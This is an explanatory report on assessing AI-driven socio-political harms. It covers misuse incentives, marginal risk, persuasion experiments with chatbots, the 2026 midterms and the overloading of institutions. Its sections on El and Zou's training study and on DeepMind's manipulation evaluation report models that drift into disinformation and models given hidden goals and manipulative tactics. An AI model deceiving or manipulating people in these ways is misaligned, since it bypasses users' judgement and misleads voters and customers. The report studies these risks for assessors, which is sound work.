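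The mathematics centers on the expected annual loss, λξ, where λ is the expected number of events in a year and ξ is the average loss from each. An event that happens once in 50 years and costs $500 million has an expected loss of $10 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare their method with an analyst who studies only what has already happened and who notices an imagined risk with probability π. On average, this analyst underestimates the loss by (1 − π)λξ. If π is 0.3, the analyst misses $7 million of the $10 million.

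This may make speculation look better than it is, because the model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Nobody can check that assumption for an event that hasn't happened. If fear leads the underwriters to estimate $50 million, five times the true loss, they are wrong by $40 million, which is much worse than missing $7 million.

Carpenter and colleagues recognise this problem and show that anxious underwriters could raise the estimate enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology, in which case someone who had ignored the scenario might do better. They propose separating the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters, so that the underwriters can read a frightening story sceptically and give it a low probability. That should help if the underwriters are more level-headed than the writers, but the paper offers only a formal model, with no experiment.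 Carpenter and colleagues say that the best way to find out whether the method is useless is to try it.

The method also fits some socio-political harms badly. The model covers sudden losses and deliberately excludes risks that change slowly, so it would leave out a ten-year decline in trust in the courts. Underwriters have long experience of what damaged buildings cost, but no claims data exist for a corrupted referendum.

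Still, assessors can borrow two of its practices without the mathematics. One is to have some people write the scenario and others estimate its probability. The other is to include a point at which somebody could have prevented the loss, because a scenario without one may frighten people without showing them what to do. In the quarry case, the developer could notice 200 similar characters in one customer's account, or the administrators of the local groups could check new members.

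### When misuse pays

The motive link needs more than the remark that bad people exist. A simple formula expresses the misuse incentive. An actor proceeds if

pG − C − qL > 0

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from success, C the cost of the attempt, q the chance of being caught and L the penalty. Economists have long modelled crime in roughly this way.

Suppose the consultant has a 10% chance of swinging the quarry vote and earning the $100,000 bonus, so the expected gain is $10,000. The consultant also has a 5% chance of getting caught, which would cost $100,000 in fines and lost clients, so the expected penalty is $5,000. The consultant will go ahead only if the operation costs less than the remaining $5,000. Hired writers would cost $8,000, but with the model the whole operation costs $3,000.

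| Situation | pG | C | qL | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | $10,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |
| The model | $10,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | +$2,000 |
| The model at no cost, in a town where p is 2% | $2,000 | $0 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |
| The model, with monitoring that raises q to 8% | $10,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 | −$1,000 |
| The model, with fact-checking that lowers p to 7% | $7,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | −$1,000 |

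The model changes the consultant's decision by cutting the cost from $8,000 to $3,000. Its posts are no more persuasive than the hired writers' posts, so a test of persuasion would show no difference.

In a town where the vote is not close, a consultant with a 2% chance of success would not run the operation even if the model were free, because the expected penalty alone is larger than the expected gain. The decision would change only if the model made success more likely or the operation harder to trace. If the chance of getting caught fell to 1%, for example, the expected penalty would drop to $1,000, and any operation that cost less than $1,000 would be profitable on average.

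The last two rows of the table show safeguards that don't require the model to refuse anything. A developer can raise q by watching for groups of fake personas, and a newspaper can lower p by checking claims quickly. In this example, either safeguard is enough to deter the consultant.

An assessor can collect evidence for each term. Tests of how much work the model saves, along with prices, help estimate C, and persuasion trials help somewhat with p. Contracts and court cases show what people gain, and the record of prosecutions gives an idea of q and L. These estimates will be rough. If p could be from 8% to 12%, the highest cost at which the consultant proceeds ranges from $3,000 to $7,000. The $3,000 operation only breaks even when p is 8%, so the assessor should report that the consultant may or may not proceed.

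The formula has weaknesses. People act on their own beliefs about p, and a consultant who has read exaggerated claims about AI may think the chance is 30%. The attempt would probably fail, but it could still damage the town's debate. Many actors want something other than money, such as a friendly government next door or revenge on an employer, and an assessor can only guess how much they value it. A foreign official who expects never to face a court has an L close to zero. Some people don't calculate at all, and those who do may find a better use for their time, since a positive result means only that misuse is better for them than doing nothing.

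The formula is still worth using because the assessor must state what the actor would gain and what holds the actor back. An assessor who cannot estimate G even roughly probably doesn't yet know who the actor is.

### What the model adds

The incentive model also helps explain marginal risk, which is the risk an AI model adds beyond that of existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) centres its method for assessing misuse on this idea. The paper is about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, but its reasoning also applies to closed models.

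If hired writers are the only alternative, the consultant goes ahead only with the new model, which therefore adds a 10% chance of a corrupted vote. If an older model could already do the work for $3,500, the consultant would go ahead without the new model, expecting to make $1,500, and the new model would only save $500. The chance of a corrupted vote would be 10% with or without the new model, so the marginal risk from this consultant would be zero. The result differs between the two cases because the consultant's alternatives differ, even though the new model's abilities and test scores are the same.

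Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. The assessor describes the threat and the likely actors, the risk that exists without the model, and the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a phishing email has to get past the same filters whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes good phishing emails may add less risk than an assessor would expect from the emails alone.

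Assessors can easily overlook how defenders adapt. In the quarry case, fact-checking lowers p to 7% and the operation is no longer worthwhile, so an assessor who ignores the newspaper will overestimate the harm. But newspapers take time to adapt and the town votes only once, so an assessor should estimate the harm both before and after defenders adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to voice-cloning scams, against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They conclude only that these six studies do not by themselves show that open models increase the risk to society, not that the studies were wrong. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't prove that open models are safe, because a study that never looked at existing defences leaves the marginal risk unknown.

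They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because open models let people without any skill make images of a chosen person on an ordinary laptop, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. They reached this view even though image editors and cruder AI tools had existed for years and one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women.

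The verdict on software flaws dates from February 2024 and is based on the assumption that defenders keep better access to the best tools. It is a poor guide to a model like OpenAI's Astra. Marginal risk changes whenever models, prices or defences change, so an assessor cannot apply an old verdict to a new model.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover harms that nobody has thought of. Both limits matter when deciding whether to release a model, but neither makes it less useful to ask what would have happened without it.

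### Lawful actors

The consultant knows the plan is dishonest. Firms and campaigns can also benefit from manipulative systems while staying within the law, or without noticing what their systems do. The Code's non-exhaustive list of risk sources includes the motivation of malicious actors but not the ordinary wish to sell more.

Suppose a retailer can earn an extra $30,000 a year by spending $10,000 to train a model to write product descriptions that sell better. Some of the descriptions will mislead customers, and the retailer faces a 1% chance of a $500,000 fine, which is an expected penalty of $5,000. The retailer still expects to gain $15,000. The fine would deter it only if the chance of paying rose to 4% or more. This calculation leaves out the customers' losses, and a rival who writes honest descriptions may lose business.

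*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether a model learns to deceive when its owner trains it only to win. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, writing statements for election candidates, and writing social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who chose between the messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning ones. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

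Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the original product description, biography or article, and flagged false or harmful content. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. These are some of the results for text feedback:

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of false content | Before training | After training |
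|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract gives more dramatic figures, but it combines some results from different models. It puts Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Each row above covers one model and one training method.

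The clearest result is that disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts, an increase of about 32 false posts in every 1,024. Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches is much weaker evidence, since it amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, its results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so a difference this small could easily be noise. Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training.

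El and Zou report that harmful content rose in nine of ten cases. This count includes populist rhetoric, which rose from 23.0% to 25.0% in Llama's election statements. They treat such rhetoric as harmful because it often oversimplifies, blames scapegoats and erodes trust in institutions. Many voters would disagree, and an assessor who judges persuasion by its methods rather than its message should probably not count populist rhetoric as a harm unless the statements are also false.

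El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by age, income and similar details instead of life stories. Populism and misleading sales pitches increased again, by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. How much a model learns to deceive therefore seems to depend a good deal on its audience.

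They also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained version. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the gain in sales appeal carries over to real readers, at least when they are only asked what they would rather buy, but not that the deception does. Real customers can return a disappointing product and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims in a way their simulated audience could not.

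The experiment supports the pathway's link between an ordinary commercial motive and a harmful action, but provides little evidence about exposure or response. If a campaign sent a million messages and Llama's election results held outside the simulation, about 13,000 more of them would contain disinformation, without anyone at the campaign having asked for it. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election content through OpenAI's service, the company's checks rejected the job. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media, so a retailer could use the service but a campaign would have to look elsewhere.

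### Misuse that developers have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports on misuse that their investigators have found and stopped, including scams, influence operations and cyberattacks. These cases give an assessor evidence for several links at once, because someone who opened an account and put in the work evidently had a motive and access, and thought the attempt worthwhile. The reports are weaker evidence of exposure and harm, since the company often cannot track the material once it leaves the product.

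A company's reports of misuse are a poor guide to how common each kind is, because they contain only what the company detected and chose to publish. Suppose 100 gangs of scammers and 100 government operations use a model, and investigators catch 60 of the gangs and 10 of the government operations. A reader of the report would think scams were six times as common as government operations, when the numbers are equal. The most careful actors are the least likely to appear, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no record with its developer.

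Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the number of reported cases doubles, the cause may be more misuse or more investigators. The assessor can reasonably treat a reported case as proof that the early steps toward harm can happen, and the number of cases as a minimum. The absence of reported cases of some misuse is reassuring only if the company would have had a good chance of catching it. Police records and the platforms' own investigations miss different cases, so they are a useful check.

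### How scenarios go wrong

The most common mistake is to assume a motive because the capability exists. Suppose a model can forge a convincing court judgment in minutes. Anyone who relies on the forgery in court is likely to be caught, because a clerk can look up the original, so for most people it isn't worth the risk. It might be worth the risk for a fraudster who shows it only to a frightened tenant, but that is a different pathway with a different victim. The opposite mistake is to decide that nobody would bother because the assessor cannot think of a reason. The best remedy is to ask fraud investigators.

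Assessors also leave out links in the causal chain, most often exposure. The argument "The model writes persuasive posts, so voters will be misled" omits the step in which the posts reach the voters. If 2% of the town's voters read the local groups and the posts persuade one reader in ten, they change the minds of 0.2% of voters. That is far below the 10% that a trial would report, though it could still decide a very close vote.

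Some scenarios are so vivid that readers overestimate how likely they are. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. If a pathway has seven steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all seven happen is about 21%. A reader who finds every step convincing may well think the whole scenario is about 80% likely.

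Assessors can also discount a detailed scenario too much. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, but an insurer can't use that figure to judge the risk of terrorism. The details help an assessor estimate the loss, while the probability should cover the whole class of similar events. For the quarry vote, that class would include other consultants, other lies and other ways to reach the residents.

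An assessor can test whether a story's vividness raises probability estimates by giving one group of estimators only the bare chain of links and another group the full story. Both groups estimate the probability that events will happen exactly as described. The full story can't be more probable than the bare chain, because it adds conditions and removes none. If the second group still gives clearly higher estimates, the vividness is probably responsible, and the assessor should use the first group's estimate.

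## Estimating manipulation at scale

Many pathways to socio-political harm depend on how many people change their minds. Researchers can measure how far a conversation with a chatbot moves the opinions of study volunteers. The assessor then has to estimate from those results what would happen among millions of voters who did not volunteer.

For an election, the estimate is a product of five terms:

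votes changed = N × r × e × c × d

Here N is the number of voters, r is the share of voters the operation reaches, e is the share of those reached who engage with it, c is the share of those engaged who change their vote, and d is the share of those changes that last until polling day. In an experiment, r and e are close to 1 because the researchers recruit and pay the participants. The results help estimate c, usually from participants' answers to a question about their opinions, and sometimes d.

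### What a conversation does to opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, also published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, agreement afterward was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

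Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open model more persuasive by using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to get past any developer's safeguards.

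Only part of this persuasion is manipulation. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But when the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, so an assessor who counted all 9.4 points as manipulation would overstate the harm.

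In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. In the United States, about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. That is considerably more than video advertisements usually achieve.

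Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the models were more persuasive when they used facts than when they discussed the candidates' personalities, but some of their factual claims were wrong even though they had been told to be truthful. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt whether the results apply to real campaigns. People might be less guarded with a chatbot whose aims they did not know, or they might stop reading.

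### Compared with human persuaders

To judge marginal risk, the assessor also needs to know how persuasive a model is compared with the people a campaign could hire. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They measured the change in agreement relative to a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

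| Persuader | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. They gained about one point, which could have been due to chance.

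The models seem to have won by writing more and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. A model with those limits would still matter to an assessor, because a campaign could run thousands of copies of it, far more than the number of elite debaters it could hire.

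In another of the experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The effect therefore extends to behaviour, at least when very little money is at stake.

None of this required manipulation, but the participants had little protection against it. They were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much opinion change as true ones. They also did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

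### Instructions to manipulate

Google DeepMind researchers tried to measure manipulation directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In each conversation, they gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering money into the riskier of two funds. They also instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided cards instead of talking to a model.

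Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how often participants changed their beliefs or acted on them. For the first measure, they used another model to search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of those from the other version.

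More manipulation often made no difference to the outcome. On public policy, the version instructed to manipulate and the version without such instructions both changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the manipulative version did better than the other on only one measure, the share of participants whose existing view grew stronger. In health, it made more people switch their preference between two food supplements. The version without such instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

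Participants' beliefs changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, because the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

How often a model produces manipulative replies is therefore a poor guide to how often those replies work. A developer could halve the number of manipulative replies without reducing the number of people who change their minds. The count still matters because manipulation is an attempt to bypass people's judgement, which wrongs them even when it fails.

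The measure of success does not distinguish someone who changes their mind after hearing a sound argument from someone who gives in to fear. The difference between the two versions comes closest to measuring the effect of manipulation itself, and on public policy it was too small to detect. This difference probably understates the effect, because the second version also hid its goal and sometimes manipulated people.

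The results also transfer badly between countries and domains. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. Akbulut and colleagues report most of their results as odds ratios relative to the cards, which an assessor cannot put directly into the formula for votes. Doubling the odds adds about one person in 100 if 1% of card readers change their minds, but about eight in 100 if 10% do.

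The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and participants had only a small bonus at stake. Google DeepMind uses these tests to track its manipulation threshold, but King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

### Reaching people who did not sign up

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Voters have to receive a message before they decide whether to accept it, but most experiments measure only acceptance.

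To study the first step, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot about politics, and in one campaign they offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. By contrast, paid participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues stayed for seven exchanges on average, even though they could have left after two and still collected their fee. However, they had already set aside time for a survey, unlike someone scrolling through a social network.

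An actor who controls a chatbot that people already use doesn't need to find an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A developer could train its model to favour one party, or an intruder could alter the model to do the same. The assessor should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of actor, because the same persuasive ability is much more useful to someone who already has an audience.

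### Fading and counter-persuasion

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found 36% to 42% of it left after a month, and Lin and colleagues found roughly a third left after a little longer. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had argued with AI models, debaters or canvassers five to ten months earlier. The effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give.

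The value of d therefore depends on how long before the vote the conversation takes place. A conversation in spring may retain about a seventh of its effect by autumn, while the effect of a lie told on the eve of the vote has to last only one day. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, or people might get tired of them, and these experiments do not show which.

Opponents also respond, but most experiments measure opinions before they can. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics, and it persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. Opponents might therefore do better by attacking a chatbot's neutrality than by rebutting each of its arguments. Telling people that they are talking to a machine seems to have less effect. Chen and colleagues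 found no significant difference between a chatbot that said it was human and one that said it was an AI.

If both parties use equally good chatbots, their effects on the election result may roughly cancel. They would not cancel if a company that supplies both parties let its models argue well for only one of them. Even when the effects cancel, voters on both sides may still have heard many false claims, so an estimate of the net change in votes does not cover all the harm.

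### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues combined receiving and accepting into one figure, the cost of persuading a voter. Their first experiment, with 5,198 people, measured support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A three-minute video of a teacher and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of each increase remained five weeks later.

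For ordinary campaigning, Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per 1,000 views of a video advertisement. They assumed that only 1% of the lasting effect would remain outside a survey, because survey participants have to watch the video attentively. This leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

The researchers paid between $2.39 and $3.68 per chatbot conversation, depending on whether they recruited people through a survey site or through Meta. They assumed that the whole lasting effect would survive, so one conversation in 20 would persuade a voter, at a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter.

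The comparison depends heavily on treating the two methods differently. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of the advertisement's effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They chose the lowest because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, and they acknowledge that the chatbot's effect could be too high. Their figures give quite different results under other assumptions:

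| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertising | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertising, 100% for the chatbot (as published) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for advertising, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | about $340–530 |

Discounting the chatbot's effect less is reasonable, since people who choose to talk to it are at least paying attention. But at the experts' median estimate, advertising is cheaper even if the chatbot's effect is just as large outside the survey. The published figures are better evidence that recruiting people is expensive than that chatbots are cheap.

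Chatbots were also harder to scale. Chatbot conversations with every American on the survey site would have persuaded about 5,500 people. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would have persuaded about 57,000, if the response stayed the same. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but expected that this could change.

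Half of that conclusion is already out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested models from 2025 and found that a conversation raised support for the same immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least, though Grok still did better than the advertisement. If the lasting effect also grew by half, the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot would fall to about $32–49 on the original assumptions. A more persuasive model would still have no effect on the 99 people in 100 who never reply to it.

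### An invented election

Suppose a country has 10 million voters and a foreign group runs a political chatbot there. The chatbot reaches 5% of voters, or 500,000 people, and 20% of those, or 100,000, talk to it. It changes the intended vote of 4% of the people it talks to, or 4,000, and a third of those changes last until polling day, so the group changes about 1,300 votes.

An assessor who applied the 4% from an experiment to everyone would get 400,000 votes, which is 300 times the estimate that adjusts for reach (a factor of 20), engagement (a factor of 5) and persistence (a factor of 3).

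| Case | Reached | Engage | Change vote | Last | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign group | 5% | 20% | 4% | 1/3 | about 1,300 |
| Engagement as low as on Meta | 5% | 0.9% | 4% | 1/3 | 60 |
| All conversations on the last day | 5% | 20% | 4% | all | 4,000 |
| A chatbot that half the voters already ask about politics | 50% | 100% | 4% | 1/3 | about 67,000 |
| The experiment applied to everyone | 100% | 100% | 4% | all | 400,000 |

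The chatbot is equally persuasive in every row. The result depends on who runs the chatbot and when, and testing the model cannot determine either.

Even 1,300 changed votes could decide a close election. If each of those voters switches from one of two candidates to the other, the margin changes by about 2,600, nearly five times the 537 votes that decided Florida in 2000. A change of that size would not alter the outcome of most national elections, so the assessor also needs to estimate how likely a very close result is.

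The estimate should be a range. If each of the four shares could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 81 if all the errors went the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, so a more reasonable range extends a factor of about nine in either direction, from roughly 150 to 12,000 votes.

However, the shares may not be independent. People willing to discuss a candidate with a chatbot may mostly support that candidate already. If 80,000 of the 100,000 do, only 20,000 are left to persuade, and the same rates give fewer than 300 votes.

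### Points on a scale are not votes

The 4% in this example is an assumption about votes. It can't be taken from the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which support moved by nearly four points on a rating scale, because the same average shift can change different numbers of votes. If the average rating of a candidate among 100 voters rises by four points, all of them could have gone from 20 to 24 and still not vote for her, or four could have gone from 0 to 100 and now vote for her while the rest didn't change.

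Counting people who switch from opposing a policy to supporting it is better. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with various human persuaders. But people who change their minds about one policy usually have other reasons for choosing a party. Chen and colleagues describe their result as a cost per vote, although they measured support for a policy on college fees.

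Lin and colleagues analysed vote choice separately from attitudes, which is closer to what an assessor needs. But stated intentions can differ from votes cast, partly because some people who intend to vote stay at home. An assessor who has only a change on an attitude scale also has to estimate how that change converts into votes, then record and justify that uncertain estimate.

### The midterms of November 2026

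The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Intelligence agencies had warned of covert online campaigns, increasingly run with AI, linked to Russia and other governments. By the last weekend before the vote, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 AI-generated advertisements backed by more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*.

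Connecticut Public's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports that more than 90% of that money supported Republicans. One advertisement showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, and Democrats won nationally in a landslide that many polls had predicted.

Foreign operations mostly failed to find an audience. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mainly from accounts in their own networks. A Russian operation known as Doppelgänger posted more than 150,000 times on X, targeting Israel and France as well as the United States. Some operations may not have come to light yet, since people who were fooled have little reason to publicise it.

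None of this refutes the laboratory findings. An advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that, even when both were text, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model. Many of the advertisements also looked obviously fake. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Dallas, told a reporter that when he sees an AI advertisement, he concludes that the campaign doesn't care about what it is working on. Campaigns and covert groups reportedly also use AI to hold text conversations with voters, which a count of advertisements leaves out.

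There was also no control group, so a candidate who lost by five points might have lost by six without the advertisements, or by four. Campaigns that expected to lose may have been more willing to try something new, which would make the advertisements look less effective than they were. If campaigns would otherwise have spent the money on ordinary advertisements, the marginal effect of AI is only the difference in effect between the two kinds.

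The midterms do not support the strongest warnings either. Nobody has identified a contest that AI decided, and the operations that investigators found were small or had few real readers. The match between polls and results is less reassuring than it looks, because October polls would already reflect any opinions that manipulation had changed in September. Election results also do not measure a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which one researcher interviewed by CNA considers the bigger threat.

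The 2024 elections offer little to compare with this. Erika Fowler, a director of the Wesleyan project, estimates spending on AI-generated advertisements that year at about $50,000, far too little to have a visible effect on a presidential race. The American experiment by Lin and colleagues, which dealt with that race, is evidence that chatbots could change the preferences of people who talked with them, but it does not show that any campaign's chatbot did so.

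The midterms bear most directly on reach. They give assessors good reason to lower r for a foreign group that starts with fake accounts and no followers, though by less if platforms and AI companies kept the audience small. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication in Singapore, thinks it is too early to know whether the companies' safeguards worked. The midterms give no reason to change c, because nobody measured how voters responded to a conversation.

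## Assessing effects on institutions

AI can damage an institution without changing anyone's political opinions. For example, a court can fall two years behind on its cases, or a ministry can lose the last people who knew how to check a calculation, without any change in opinion polls.

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) defines institutions as shared norms and values that govern a field such as medicine or education, and distinguishes them from organisations such as hospitals and schools, which put the norms into practice. Assessors need something easier to observe, so here an institution means a set of roles and rules that people rely on to settle questions they can't settle alone (such as who owes money, whether a drug works or who governs), together with the bodies that apply them.

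AI damages an institution if it makes the institution's answers slower, less accurate, harder to challenge, or less believed by people who have no good reason to doubt them. When a newspaper goes bankrupt, an organisation is lost, but the press as an institution also suffers if nobody else then reads the council's accounts.

### Overload by cheap submissions

Many public bodies accept submissions from anyone, and the effort of writing one used to limit how many they received. Language models can now do most of the writing, but staff still have to read and check each submission. As the number rises, they have to make everyone wait, read less carefully, or turn away people they don't know.

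Delays can grow much faster than submissions. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and one office deals with them in turn, a case spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) days in the office, where μ is the number of cases the office can finish in a day and λ is the number that arrive. If the office can finish 100 cases a day and receives 80, the average is a twentieth of a day. If it receives 95, the average is a fifth of a day, so 19% more cases make the delay four times as long.

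One of the clearest examples is curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. The project paid people who reported security flaws until January 2026, when its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. By his account, more than 15% of reports were genuine in earlier years, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. Volunteers went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to at least 20. But the payments had also given careless people a reason to submit reports, and Stenberg has praised skilled researchers whose AI tools found dozens of real bugs in curl.

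Public consultations were flooded with fake comments before language models were good enough to write them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software. A language model could make each comment different, so officials could no longer find the fakes by looking for repeated text. The marginal risk from language models is the additional harm that results from fakes being harder to detect.

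In peer review, where researchers judge each other's papers before publication, AI can write both the papers and the reviews. Researchers at Stanford estimated in 2024 that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. This estimate measures use rather than harm, since a reviewer does no harm by using a model to tidy up clumsy English.

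In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Judges in many countries have since faced similar filings. The number of known cases is a minimum, although invented citations, like forged judgments, are among the easier false submissions to catch.

The most useful indicator of overload is staff hours spent per valid submission, considered together with waiting times. Counting submissions alone would make a rise in justified claims look like damage.

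### Loss of trust in evidence

Convincing forgeries also weaken genuine evidence. Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, they give less weight to all recordings, and someone caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. A court must then pay experts to authenticate the evidence or decide without it.

Suppose a judge thinks a man is as likely to have threatened his neighbour as not. If he did, there is an 80% chance that a recording would reach the court. If he didn't, there is a 1% chance that someone would have forged one. A recording then makes the odds 80 to 1 that he made the threat. If the chance of forgery rises to 20%, even a genuine recording makes the odds only 4 to 1, which is too low for a criminal conviction.

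A suitable indicator is how often parties dispute the authenticity of evidence, along with the share of disputes in which the evidence turns out to be real. If that share rises, people are probably learning to dismiss real evidence. General trust polls are a poor substitute because trust in many institutions was falling long before AI-generated video existed.

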